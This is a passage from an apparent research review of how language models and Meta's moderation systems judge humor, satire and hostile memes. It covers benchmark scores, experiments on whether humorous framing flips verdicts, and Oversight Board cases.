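Other mistakes do come from missing the joke. In one joke, the question is what you get when you cross human and goat DNA, and the punchline is "Thrown out of the zoo." GPT-5.2 explained this as harmless wordplay about mixing DNA and missed the suggestion of bestiality. It also flagged a pun about "fat computers" that eat "megabytes," on the grounds that the pun could encourage body shaming.

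Sharshar and colleagues identify misunderstanding and a more permissive standard as common causes of error, but they don't count how often each occurs. Their results therefore don't show how many of the implicitly harmful English memes that GPT-5.2 passed as harmless were jokes it failed to understand.

The prompts also make text and memes hard to compare. For text, the researchers asked whether a joke contained anything "sensitive, offensive, inappropriate, or harmful" to anyone, which is close to the annotators' broad guideline. The prompt for memes was narrower. This difference in wording could explain some of the gap between GPT-5.2's 87.9% on implicit harm in English text and its 49.7% in English memes.

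The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 for text and 0.85 for memes, compared with 0.52 for offensiveness in HaHackathon. Checking whether a joke has a sensitive theme is probably easier than judging how offensive it is, so the high agreement doesn't show that the labels match a typical rule against harm. All seven annotators were native Arabic speakers, and five lived in the Middle East or North Africa. British or American annotators might have labeled the English jokes differently.

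Sharshar and colleagues suggest that stricter safeguards contributed to Gemini 3 Pro's low scores, because the study counted blocked or empty replies as "harmful." This can't explain the model's low recall, since counting a reply as harmful can't lower recall. Such replies were also rare. Gemini 3 Pro gave them for 18 of the 6,005 memes, and GPT-5.2 for 13.

### Reasoning on and off

Judging a meme takes several steps, so models that reason step by step seem well suited to the task. *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes?* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with and without such reasoning on 2,000 memes from the Hateful Memes competition, 750 of them hateful. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, is specially trained to reason, while the researchers prompted others, such as GPT-4.1, to do so.

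The accuracy figures in the table are as published. The other two columns are calculated from the published F1 scores, assuming each score covers all 2,000 memes. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Hateful memes caught | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64.2% → 60.0% | 24% → 62% | 12% → 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 63.0% → 65.3% | 84% → 78% | 50% → 42% |
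| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 65.6% → 70.2% | 74% → 73% | 39% → 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.2% → 65.5% | 84% → 81% | 46% → 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3% → 74.1% | 68% → 61% | 27% → 18% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for four of these five models, with the largest gain in the one that had special training. Judging by the F1 scores, GPT-4.1 caught fewer hateful memes when it reasoned, and its accuracy rose because it wrongly flagged far fewer harmless ones. The Qwen and Gemma models also improved by flagging fewer memes. Kmainasi and colleagues give a different explanation, attributing the gains mainly to fewer missed hateful memes.

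Llama, which had flagged very little without reasoning, was the only model that caught more hateful memes with it. Its accuracy fell because it also flagged many more harmless memes. A platform mainly concerned about missed hate might still prefer Llama with reasoning.

The researchers also tested Llama 4 Scout, whose accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.4%. Its F1 scores are mathematically impossible for a test set with this mix of hateful and harmless memes, so they may cover only some of the memes.

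An earlier study of sarcasm, *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), tested eleven language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on six datasets. Giving a model a few labeled examples worked better than also asking it to reason through the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step logic is a poor fit because people recognize sarcasm intuitively. That may be true, but the tested models came before models trained specifically to reason, so the result is weak evidence about those newer models.

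Reasoning can also make a wrong verdict sound convincing. *ExPO-HM* (2025) gives the example of a meme labeled as hateful and captioned "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet." A model trained to explain its verdicts interpreted "potato" as a pun on the letter P, called the meme a light-hearted joke and classified it as not hateful.

Training a model to explain before it judges does not guarantee higher accuracy. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to explain first, it reached 72.0% accuracy on Hateful Memes, compared with 75.6% when they trained it to answer directly. Kmainasi and colleagues did combine reasoning with high accuracy, reaching 81.2% with an 8-billion-parameter model. But the model's outputs became much shorter during the last stage of training, apparently because it learned to compress its reasoning. It may have needed little written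 reasoning once it had learned the task.

### Large general models against small trained ones

On most of these tests, a small model trained on labels from the same dataset beats a much larger model that receives only a prompt. In Gole and Miranskyy's study, GPT-4 (accuracy 0.70) was less accurate than both the fine-tuned Llama model and a 2017 program that counts pairs of words (0.77).

*SarcasmBench* shows more variation. Overall, fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa did better than the prompted ones. But GPT-4 Turbo, prompted without examples, beat RoBERTa on one set of online debates (F1 of 78.7% against 69.9%) and on the irony tweets from SemEval-2018 (76.5% against 72.0%). The large models did poorly on iSarcasmEval and another Twitter dataset, both of which contain little sarcasm. If they called too many sincere posts sarcastic, as GPT-4 did on Reddit, their scores would suffer most on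 such datasets.

For memes, Xu and colleagues compared their trained 7-billion-parameter models with ALARM, which uses a 72-billion-parameter model without training it on labels. On Hateful Memes, ALARM's accuracy (75.8%) was about the same as the small model's after ordinary fine-tuning (75.6%) and well below that of the best trained version (83.5%). On MAMI, ALARM beat ordinary fine-tuning, 81.3% to 78.9%. A larger model can therefore make up for some missing training, but how much depends on the dataset.

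Sharma and Patil ran the most recent test of leading models on harmful memes, using four chosen from a ranking of vision-language models in April 2026. They gave each model 354 COVID-19 memes from HarMeme and told it to answer only 0 or 1. All four could reason before answering. The published scores fit a split of 124 harmful and 230 harmless memes, which was used to calculate the middle columns below. The last column counts tokens, the word fragments models write in, including any hidden reasoning.

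| Model | Accuracy | Harmful memes caught | Harmless memes flagged | Tokens written per meme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 74% | 19% | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 31% | 10% | 115 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 25% | 8% | 409 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 19% | 15% | 845 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored little better than the 65% a system would get by labeling every meme harmless, and Kimi K2.6 scored worse. Sharma and Patil's small model, MemePIVOT, reached 88.0% after training on other HarMeme memes. Even BERT, trained only on the captions, averaged 75.8%, more than three of the four large models. The models that wrote the most were the least accurate, but the four models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that long reasoning caused the errors.

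These results probably understate how well the large models understand memes. The prompt defined harmful content only as content that causes or could cause harm, possibly relating to COVID-19 and targeting individuals, groups or society. Someone given that instruction would have to guess whether a rude joke about a politician's handling of the pandemic counts. MemePIVOT had many training examples from which to learn where the annotators drew the line.

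Another of Sharma and Patil's tests supports this explanation. Their MemeCF dataset has separate memes for hate, harm and sarcasm. On hate, the best prompted open model scored 70.4% and MemePIVOT 71.4%. On harm, the scores were 62.7% and 86.9%. Hate speech has a fairly well-known definition, but a meme of a matchstick figure kicking a cigarette is labelled harmful in this dataset because it refers to smoking. A model could hardly infer that from the word "harm." However, GPT-5.5 wrote the labels, which other models and then people checked, so a high score partly means agreeing with GPT-5.5.

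The small model's advantage can disappear on unfamiliar memes. Sharma and Patil's MemePIVOT was only 61.1% accurate when trained on PrideMM and tested on Hateful Memes. GPT-4.1 scored 71.3% on memes from the same collection with only a prompt and no reasoning, although the two test sets may differ. Jang and Frassinelli found the same weakness in sarcasm detectors, which did little better than chance outside their training dataset. A platform with a stable rule and thousands of its own labels may do best with a small trained model, but that model could fail when a new meme format or political event appears.

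### Models from late 2026

Few published tests cover the latest models. *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) still uses Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, as its "state-of-the-art performance benchmark" for hateful memes. Its findings may be accurate for the models it covers, but they are poor evidence about the models a platform could use now.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (October 2026) tests several models, including GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, on sentences that mix languages, as many bilingual people do online. In one set of results, none of the newer models beat GPT-5. On one measure, for example, GPT-5 scored 70.5, GPT-6.1 Sol 66.6 and GPT-6 Astra 64.0. In another set, GPT-6 Luna scored higher than GPT-5 on most measures, while the other new models had mixed results. The results suggest that a newer model isn't automatically better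 with nonliteral language, but many scores varied widely, and detecting satire is not the same as judging harm.

A stronger model might do much better on memes than the models of early 2026. It could recognize more references and make better use of a long policy or the conversation around a post. But it would still have to guess what a vague rule means, and it couldn't recover an author's intention if neither the post nor its context reveals it.

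A platform that upgrades its judge also has to check how readily the new model flags content. In *Harm or Humor*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 389 of 1,154 implicitly harmful English memes, while Gemini 3 Pro, given the same prompt, caught about 121. The number of safe memes wrongly flagged also fell, from about 178 to about 47 of 2,286. Gole and Miranskyy recommend retesting performance after every release. For harm judgments, that test should include both harmful and harmless jokes, because a change in the number of flags could otherwise be mistaken for a change in understanding.

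## Controlled experiments: how often humorous framing changes a verdict

An experiment can isolate the effect of humor by changing only the framing of a claim and checking whether the verdict changes. Comparing scores on jokes with scores on other posts can't show how much of the error comes from humor, because jokes also differ in topic, wording and length. No published experiment appears to have tested framing alone on enough posts and models to give a general rate, but several have made similar changes, and their results are still informative.

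### Measuring a flip rate

A matched pair consists of two versions of a post that make the same claim, one plainly and one as a joke. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different verdicts:

flip rate = (flips to safe + flips to harmful) / pairs

A verdict flips to safe when the system flags the plain version but passes the joke, and flips to harmful when it does the reverse. If a researcher tests 200 pairs and finds 30 flips to safe and 10 to harmful, the flip rate is 40 / 200, or 20%.

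Some of those flips may have nothing to do with humor, since a judge can also change its verdict when someone merely rewords a post. The researcher therefore tests a neutral paraphrase of each plain version as well. If the paraphrases flip 6% of the verdicts, split evenly between the two directions, the results look like this:

| | To safe | To harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke version | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) | 40 (20%) |
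| Neutral paraphrase | 6 (3%) | 6 (3%) | 12 (6%) |
| Excess | 12 points | 2 points | 14 points |

Most of the excess verdict changes let hostile jokes through. With 200 pairs, the 14 points have a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

Many studies publish only the share of each version that the system flagged. If the judge in the example flagged 120 of the plain versions (60%), it flagged 100 of the jokes (50%). That 10-point difference is only half the flip rate, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out. In general, if the system flags a share *a* of one version and *b* of the other,

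|*a* − *b*| ≤ flip rate ≤ min(*a* + *b*, 2 − *a* − *b*)

With 60% and 50%, the flip rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

A flip isn't always a mistake. Under a rule with no exception for jokes, such as the definition of hate speech in the Hateful Memes Challenge, one of the two verdicts must be wrong if both versions really make the same claim. Under a rule that exempts satire, both verdicts could be right. (With benign confounders the verdict ought to change, because they alter the meaning.)

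### How often verdicts change without a joke

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, measured the stability of verdicts from nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers asked for the same verdict ten times, added random characters to the instructions, and swapped the order of two arguments. These trivial changes altered an average of 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model.

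The researchers chose borderline items, so the rates for ordinary posts are probably lower. They also found that when the nine models initially disagreed about an item, their verdicts on it were more likely to change after someone argued with them. If humor works similarly, how often it changes a verdict will depend heavily on how many borderline posts a researcher includes.

*Jagged Judges* avoided paraphrases because a small change of wording can change the meaning, especially under a detailed policy. Some of the 6% in the invented example could therefore be reasonable responses to changes in meaning. A careful experiment would measure both paraphrases and exact repeats.

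Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, used a design that would suit testing humor well. They added a fixed piece of text before or after each of 600 chatbot replies and compared eight judges' verdicts on the original and altered versions. Because the reply itself stayed the same, they could attribute a change of verdict to the added text or to the judge's instability. They estimated each judge's instability by repeating the test, and it ranged from 0% for a simple keyword filter to 4.8%.

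Additions that changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer or a moralizing ending, flipped about 2% of correct verdicts on the two most affected language models and at most 0.6% on the others. Additions that made a new claim flipped about three times as many on the same two models. None of the additions was humorous. "Just kidding" might have an effect closer to that of a new claim than a change of tone, since it gives the judge information about the author's intention.

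The wording of the rule can also change a verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a judge that passed an AI agent's action under one wording of a policy. It flagged the same action after the researchers replaced some of the policy's words with synonyms, and again when they moved an exception to the front. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but an experiment on humor would need to keep the rule fixed, including the position of any exemption for satire.

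### The same joke from a different speaker

In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a sentence in which a person with one identity tells a joke to a person with another. Each model had to classify the speaker's intention as benign, malicious or uncertain. The researchers then swapped the speaker and the listener, keeping the joke the same. They ran every combination three times and shuffled the order of the answers.

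They used 400 jokes that mention no identity and 737 disparaging jokes from HaHackathon. In the test with disparaging jokes, neither the speaker nor the listener belonged to the group that the joke was about. For each pair of identities A and B, the researchers calculated how much the verdicts depended on the direction:

asymmetry(A, B) = (1/|*H*|) Σ [*V*(A → B) − *V*(B → A)]

Here *H* is the set of jokes, and *V* is +1 for a malicious intention, 0 for uncertain and −1 for benign. The result is positive if the models attribute more malice to A than to B. Changing one verdict from benign to malicious raises *V* by 2, and "uncertain" verdicts were rare, so an asymmetry of 0.5 means a difference of about 25 verdicts in 100.

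The table shows some of the largest differences. The last column gives the lowest flip rate consistent with the two percentages, where a flip is any change to or from "malicious".

| Speaker → listener | Subject of the joke | Malicious | Malicious after swap | Asymmetry | Lowest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied → physically disabled | No identity | 46.2% | 21.4% | 0.501 | 25% |
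| Wealthy → poor | No identity | 51.5% | 31.2% | 0.397 | 20% |
| White → Black | Chinese people | 73.1% | 44.3% | 0.595 | 29% |

Random instability can't easily explain these gaps, because random flips in the two directions would mostly cancel out. Across all pairs of identities, the average size of the asymmetry was between 0.07 and 0.20 for jokes that mention no identity, depending on the model, or a difference of roughly 4 to 10 verdicts in 100. For disparaging jokes, it was between 0.29 and 0.39, or roughly 15 to 19 verdicts in 100.

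The experiment shows that a few words of context can change how a model interprets an unchanged joke. It doesn't measure the effect of humor, because both versions are equally humorous, and judging that a joke has a malicious intention is different from judging that it breaks a rule.

Not every difference is a mistake. Kim and colleagues accept that a joke's meaning can depend on who tells it to whom, but they argue that a model should answer "uncertain" when it has so little information. The prompt may also have led the models to treat identity as important. On Grice's account of conversation, a reader who is told only two facts about the people involved would assume that those facts matter. A deployed judge could receive similar cues, since the Meta template described earlier has slots for an account's name, biography and country.

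In a separate test, Kim and colleagues asked models to write jokes and measured how often they refused. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused requests for jokes by a wealthy person about a poor person 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. For Grok 4, the difference was 3.8 points. These results don't show how the models would moderate a post, because a model might decline to write a joke that it would allow someone else to publish.

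### Serious headlines and satirical versions

*Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) compared serious headlines with satirical versions written by three language models. All the headlines came from an earlier dataset by Zachary Horvitz and colleagues. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged whether each headline was toxic. The table below gives the numbers of headlines inferred from the published percentages, and its last column applies the earlier formula.

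| Satire written by | Headlines | Serious version toxic | Satirical version toxic | Possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 82 | 81.7% | 89.0% | 7–29% |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 81.9% | 86.2% | 4–32% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 99 | 82.8% | 77.8% | 5–39% |

The satirical versions were toxic slightly more often for two of the models and slightly less often for the third, a difference of only four to six headlines in each case. Satire can also add an insult that the serious headline didn't contain, in which case the judge would be right to change its verdict.

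People had also rated how funny the satirical headlines were. For ChatGPT-3.5, the share that the judge called toxic was 6 percentage points lower among the funny headlines than among the unfunny ones. For the other two models, it was about 2 percentage points higher. The judge therefore did not consistently treat funny headlines more harshly or more leniently.

Surprisingly, the judge called about 82% of the *serious* headlines toxic. The likely explanation is the paper's rating prompt, which begins "Rate this joke" and offers the labels "not toxic", "mild toxic" and "severe toxic". If Dogra and colleagues used the same prompt for the headlines, the judge had to rate a factual report of, say, a fatal bus crash as a joke.

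The prompt also doesn't define toxicity, so the judge may have rated how unpleasant the news was. The question in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion. A sober report of a crash wouldn't fit that definition.

The answer format may also have contributed. The judge had to choose one of the three labels immediately, with no way to explain its choice or indicate that the text wasn't a joke. Two of the labels were degrees of toxicity, so if the 82% includes both, choosing "mild" in uncertain cases could have raised the figure.

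Other results in the paper also suggest that the judge is the problem. In its main experiment, six models completed jokes whose openings came from stereotypical Reddit jokes. A language model rated an average of only 35% of the completed jokes in the toxic categories, and serious news is unlikely to be more than twice as toxic as those jokes. A trained classifier labeled 71% of the same jokes toxic, so the choice of judge alone can double the figure.

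None of these explanations is certain without human toxicity labels for the headlines. Rerunning the test with "headline" instead of "joke" in the prompt would check the simplest one. The high starting rate of toxic verdicts also limits the comparison. Only 15 to 17 serious headlines in each set counted as non-toxic, so few verdicts could flip to toxic, however the satire affected the judge.

### Removing the humor from a joke

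HumorSafe, the benchmark introduced in *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026), includes 375 humorous texts from the dataset by Horvitz and colleagues, each paired with an unfunny version meant to keep its meaning. GPT-5.1 rated their toxicity, and people reviewed the ratings.

The unfunny versions were less toxic than the originals, although the paper shows the size of the change only in a chart. When language models made the texts funny again, toxicity rose. But their prompt included the pair of texts as an example, so a model could have restored the toxicity by copying the original joke.

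After this rewriting, 12% to 18% of the texts were rated mildly or severely toxic, depending on the model that rewrote them. In Dogra and colleagues' test, 78% to 89% of the satirical headlines were rated that way. The texts and the models that wrote them differed, but the gap is another sign that the judge in Dogra and colleagues' test was unusually harsh.

It is also unclear how much humor the unfunny versions had lost. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated 96% of the originals and 63% of the unfunny versions as at least amusing. Either its ratings were too high or much of the humor survived. If removing the humor worked for only a third of the texts, a 15-point effect on those texts would look like a 5-point effect overall.

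Rewriting a joke without changing its claim is also difficult. The joke about the wife and the treasure could become "It takes effort to find a good wife," which loses the threat, or "He buried his wife," which makes it explicit. A judge should rate the first version as less harmful than the joke and may well rate the second as more harmful. A lower toxicity score for the rewrite therefore doesn't show that the humor affected the verdict.

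Cui and colleagues found that humorous versions were rated as more toxic than plain ones, and Dogra and colleagues found the same for two of their three models. If the jokes contained more hostility than the plain versions, these results don't contradict the concern that humor makes the harm in hostile jokes look milder.

### Sarcasm, swearing and emoji

Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026), in *SarcasTraps*, compared sarcastic and literal hate speech without using matched pairs. They collected 479 entries from the Turkish discussion site Ekşi Sözlük, and three annotators labeled each one for hate and sarcasm:

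| | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 94 | 107 |
| Not sarcastic | 154 | 124 |

In one harmless sarcastic entry, the answer to whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world is that minibus and taxi drivers do.

Classifiers trained on existing Turkish hate speech datasets caught a smaller share of the hate when it was sarcastic. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, given only a prompt, kept a higher recall on sarcastic hate, but their precision fell substantially, meaning that more of what they flagged was not hate. The two kinds of system may therefore need different corrections.

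Precision falls partly because a smaller share of the sarcastic entries are hateful (47%, compared with 55% of the literal ones). With 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate in both groups, that difference alone would lower precision from 85% to 80%. The entries also differ in content, so the comparison can't show how many verdicts would change if the same person expressed the same view without sarcasm.

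Swear words are easier to test, because researchers can add one without changing the claim. In *Profanity as a cue* (2026), Ye, Song and colleagues added general swear words to the end of sentences and asked language models whether the results were hateful. Accuracy fell sharply on harmless sentences, as many verdicts flipped to hateful. The added words made little difference when the sentences were already hateful.

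The researchers also masked the swear words in sentences that had them. The models then caught less of the hate but classified nearly all the harmless sentences correctly. Some of the missed hate may reflect a real change in meaning, since masking a word can remove part of the insult. Llama Guard 3, a model built for moderation, was the most consistent overall.

The larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones when the researchers added swear words to harmless sentences. The language models tested had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the largest ones. Swear words could also distort experiments on humor. If the joke version of a post contains a swear word and the plain version doesn't, the judge may be reacting to the swear word rather than the humor.

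The same method would work for "just kidding," a laughing emoji or a satire label, but no published study appears to have added any of these to otherwise identical posts and counted how many verdicts changed. *The Hidden Language of Harm* (2025) comes closest. It replaced emojis that contributed to the offensiveness of tweets, and people's average offensiveness rating fell from 3.00 to 2.58 on a five-point scale. This shows that emojis can affect how people judge a post, but not what happens when someone adds a laughing emoji to an insult or how an automated judge would respond.

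### What the partial figures allow

There is still no general figure for how often humorous framing changes a verdict. Averaging the existing figures wouldn't produce one, because they measure the effects of different changes on different kinds of verdict. A platform also couldn't use them to estimate how many hostile jokes it misses, because the researchers didn't choose texts that represent a platform's posts.

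These figures help in judging future claims. A finding that humor flips 5% of a judge's verdicts means little unless researchers also measure how often that judge's verdicts flip for no reason. A rate of 25% wouldn't be surprising, given how much the speaker's identity affected some verdicts in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Studies should also report the direction of the flips, because the existing evidence doesn't show whether humor makes judges more lenient or stricter overall.

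If neutral paraphrases flip 6% of verdicts and jokes flip 11%, about 500 pairs would usually be enough for the missing experiment to detect the difference for one judge. Running the judges would be cheap, since Zhou, Ye and colleagues spent less than $10 running theirs. It would be harder to write 500 jokes that make the same claims as their plain versions and have people check that they do.

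## Observation of deployed moderation: satire removed and hostile jokes left up

Platforms have removed harmless satire and left hostile jokes up. The most detailed evidence comes from the Oversight Board, whose published decisions often explain how Meta handled a post. People made or confirmed many of the mistakes, so the cases are limited evidence of how software judges humor.

| Post | Error | Role of software | Role of people |
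|---|---|---|---|
| "Two buttons" meme about the Armenian genocide | Satire removed | None reported | Two moderators judged it a violation |
| Cartoon of Colombian police | Satire removed | Matched copies to a stored image | A reviewer stored the image by mistake |
| Parody of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz | Satire removed | None reported | Made the mistake, according to Meta |
| Squidward meme denying the Holocaust | Hostile meme left up | Closed an appeal without review | Two reviews passed it |
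| Video with a monkey emoji, Brazil | Hostile joke left up | Classifier passed it | Passed it on appeal |
| Comment with monkey emojis, Ireland | Hostile comment left up | Could not identify the language | Passed it on appeal |

### Satire that Meta removed

In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a meme in which a sweating cartoon character must choose between two buttons. A Turkish flag covered the character's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." According to the Oversight Board's 2021 decision, *"Two buttons" meme*, someone in Sri Lanka reported the post and two moderators reviewed it. One found that it broke the hate speech rule, and the other found that it broke a separate rule against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed the meme under the rule against cruel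 and insensitive content, then upheld the removal on appeal under the hate speech rule.

Facebook argued that the sweating character could be either condemning the two statements or embracing them. A majority of the Board disagreed, because people normally use this meme to expose a contradiction, and the flag showed that the contradiction was the Turkish government's. In Sperber and Wilson's terms, the user was echoing the government to mock it. A minority found the user's intention too unclear to call the post satire. The Board's members disagreed even though they had commissioned research on the political background and received 23 public comments, neither of which an ordinary moderator has.

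Facebook's rules made the decision harder. The company had dropped a general exception for humor after a civil rights audit in 2020, saying that it couldn't define what is funny in a way that worked at scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire intended to expose or criticize people, behavior or opinions, but left that exception out of its public hate speech rules. Meta (2023) wrote on its page about the case that it did not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire."

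The Board recommended publishing the satire exception, giving moderators time to consult local staff about context, letting users say in an appeal that a post was satire, and prioritizing those appeals for human review. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) reports that users have been able to explain their posts in appeals since August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram. Meta also added a note on satire to its public rules. Users submitted more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024, so even a few minutes of research on each would require a very large staff.

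It is unclear whether moderators ever got the extra time. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had put proper procedures for satire in place, but the Board's *Elon Musk Satire* notes that the company published nothing to confirm this. That case concerned an invented conversation in which a user praises the Ku Klux Klan and Hitler, and Musk replies, "Looking into this." Meta removed the post under its rule on dangerous organizations, then restored it once the Board asked. The decision doesn't specify whether a person or a machine removed the post, so it is evidence that Meta misjudged satire, but not that its software did.

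The Colombian case shows how software can multiply a person's mistake. The cartoon imitates the national police crest, with officers beating someone on the ground and a motto Meta translated as "Baton and Kick." A user posted it in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in a bank of content linked to criminal organizations.

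Once reviewers choose an image for an image bank, software converts it into a string of data called a hash, searches the platform for matching images, and takes whatever action Meta has set for that bank. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered this bank. The cartoon was added anyway because of what Meta called a reviewer's mistake, and the software then removed copies of it.

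Users appealed 215 of these removals, and reviewers restored the post in 210 cases (98%). In the case that reached the Board, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, against violence and incitement. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta didn't let the Board publish the total number of removals, so outsiders can't tell how many users never appealed.

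Matching software doesn't interpret images, so even a model that understood satire perfectly would have prevented the removals only if Meta had used it to check the bank. Correcting the bank entry would have stopped them. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals.

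In August 2024, a Facebook user shared the poster for the comedy *Dumb and Dumber*, edited to show the faces of Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for US president, and her running mate Tim Walz. As in the original, the two figures pinch each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the image under a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop," then restored it when the Oversight Board took an interest. The Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* calls the image instantly recognizable as satire and criticizes Meta's "systems and resources." The removal looks like a typical failure of automation, but the Board does not specify who or what made the decision.

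A Meta spokesperson blamed human error, according to Reuters' *Facebook should keep up satirical Harris-Walz nipple-pinching post, oversight board says* (2024). That brief statement is the only evidence that the error was human, and nobody outside the company can check it. But without it, readers might well have blamed Meta's AI.

Software may still remove a lot of satire. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports frequent complaints that automated systems, and sometimes human reviewers, can't tell hate speech from posts that mock or condemn it. The benchmark results make these complaints plausible, but none of these four satire cases documents a classifier making that mistake.

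### Hostile posts that stayed up

The clearest case of a classifier missing a hostile joke comes from Brazil. In May 2025, a Facebook user posted a scene from the film *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labeled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a monkey emoji. The joke compares young Brazilian players, many of them Black, to a monkey, but a viewer has to combine the clip, the text and the emoji to understand the comparison.

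The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) covers this post and a comment on an Irish video about a racist incident. In the comment, which is more of a taunt than a joke, the user looked forward to "glorious fun" with the monkey emojis "out in the street" and added laughing emojis.

Meta's software had flagged both posts as possible violations. The classifier then wrongly judged the Brazilian video acceptable. It didn't judge the content of the Irish comment and took no action, because it couldn't confidently identify the language, which was English.

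Twelve people reported the video and 62 reported the comment, but Meta prioritized neither post for human review. When users appealed, human reviewers left both up. A routing fault had sent the Brazilian video to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Meta blamed the reviewers' mistakes partly on ambiguous context and incomplete review. It removed both posts in July, after the Board selected the cases.

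Part of the classifier's failure may have resulted from deliberate policy. Meta told the Board that its classifiers prioritize only explicit hate speech, to limit wrongful removals. The Board examined the 150 most popular public posts with the monkey emoji and found that most were videos of monkeys, memes or lighthearted pranks. Some users who appeared to be Black used the emoji about themselves, or to discuss racism. A classifier that treated the emoji as a strong sign of hate would catch the Brazilian joke but also remove many harmless posts.

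LLMs played no part in either decision. Meta had begun using them for second opinions, but mainly on posts that other systems had already flagged for removal. A check at that stage can prevent satire from being removed, but it can't catch a hostile joke that those systems didn't flag. The posts predate Meta's wider use of AI in 2026, so the cases don't test its newest systems.

The Jerusalem Post's *Oversight board overturns Meta's decision on Holocaust denial post* describes an older case, a September 2020 meme that used Squidward, a character from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, to question the number of Holocaust victims and the existence of crematoria at Auschwitz. Users reported it six times, which led to four automated reviews and two human ones, according to The Times of Israel's *Meta failing to catch Holocaust denial memes and innuendo, oversight panel concludes*. The human reviewers left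 the meme up both times.

Meta did not ban Holocaust denial until October 2020, so a verdict before then may have been correct under the rules at the time. But a user reported the meme again in May 2023 and then appealed. The Oversight Board found that Meta's system closed the appeal automatically, under a policy that dated from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and reduced the number of reports sent to reviewers. No benchmark measures this kind of software failure, because no person or system judged the meme at that stage.

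Automated systems also missed a Polish post that showed a striped curtain in the colors of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves." The user had admitted to transphobia in their profile. The Board's paper on automation attributes the failure to the systems overlooking such clues. The context that would have settled the meaning was available in this case, unlike in tests that give a model only the post.

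### Meta's shift toward user reports

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced a change in how it enforces many of its rules. Its systems had previously found and removed hateful posts without waiting for a complaint. They can still detect such posts, but Meta told the Board in the emoji cases that removals now depend on reports from users or its trusted partner organizations. Meta may still remove posts proactively in countries in crisis and for some specific risks, such as voter suppression.

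The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* quotes Meta as saying that it made the change to reduce mistakes. Satire that nobody reports probably benefits, because a classifier's error no longer leads to its removal. A hostile joke in a group where everyone enjoys it probably benefits too, because the people it targets may never see it and those who do see it have no reason to report it.

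User reports don't guarantee a correct decision either. The Armenian genocide meme came down after a user reported it, while the Irish comment stayed up despite 62 reports. Meta has published no figures on how the change affected errors on humor.

### Independent tests of moderation tools

Researchers can't usually see a platform's internal moderation decisions, but they can send text to commercial tools that a platform might use. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million English sentences: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large, Google's Perspective, and dedicated moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral.

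The researchers generated the sentences from templates rather than using real comments. Some combined a slur with praise, as in "All [slur] are great people." Someone could write this as sarcastic abuse, or members of the group could say it affectionately about themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's hate scores for positive sentences containing slurs against Black people ranged from 0.855 to 0.998. OpenAI's moderation tool scored them between 0.018 and 0.142, far below the threshold of about 0.40 at which it starts to flag hate.

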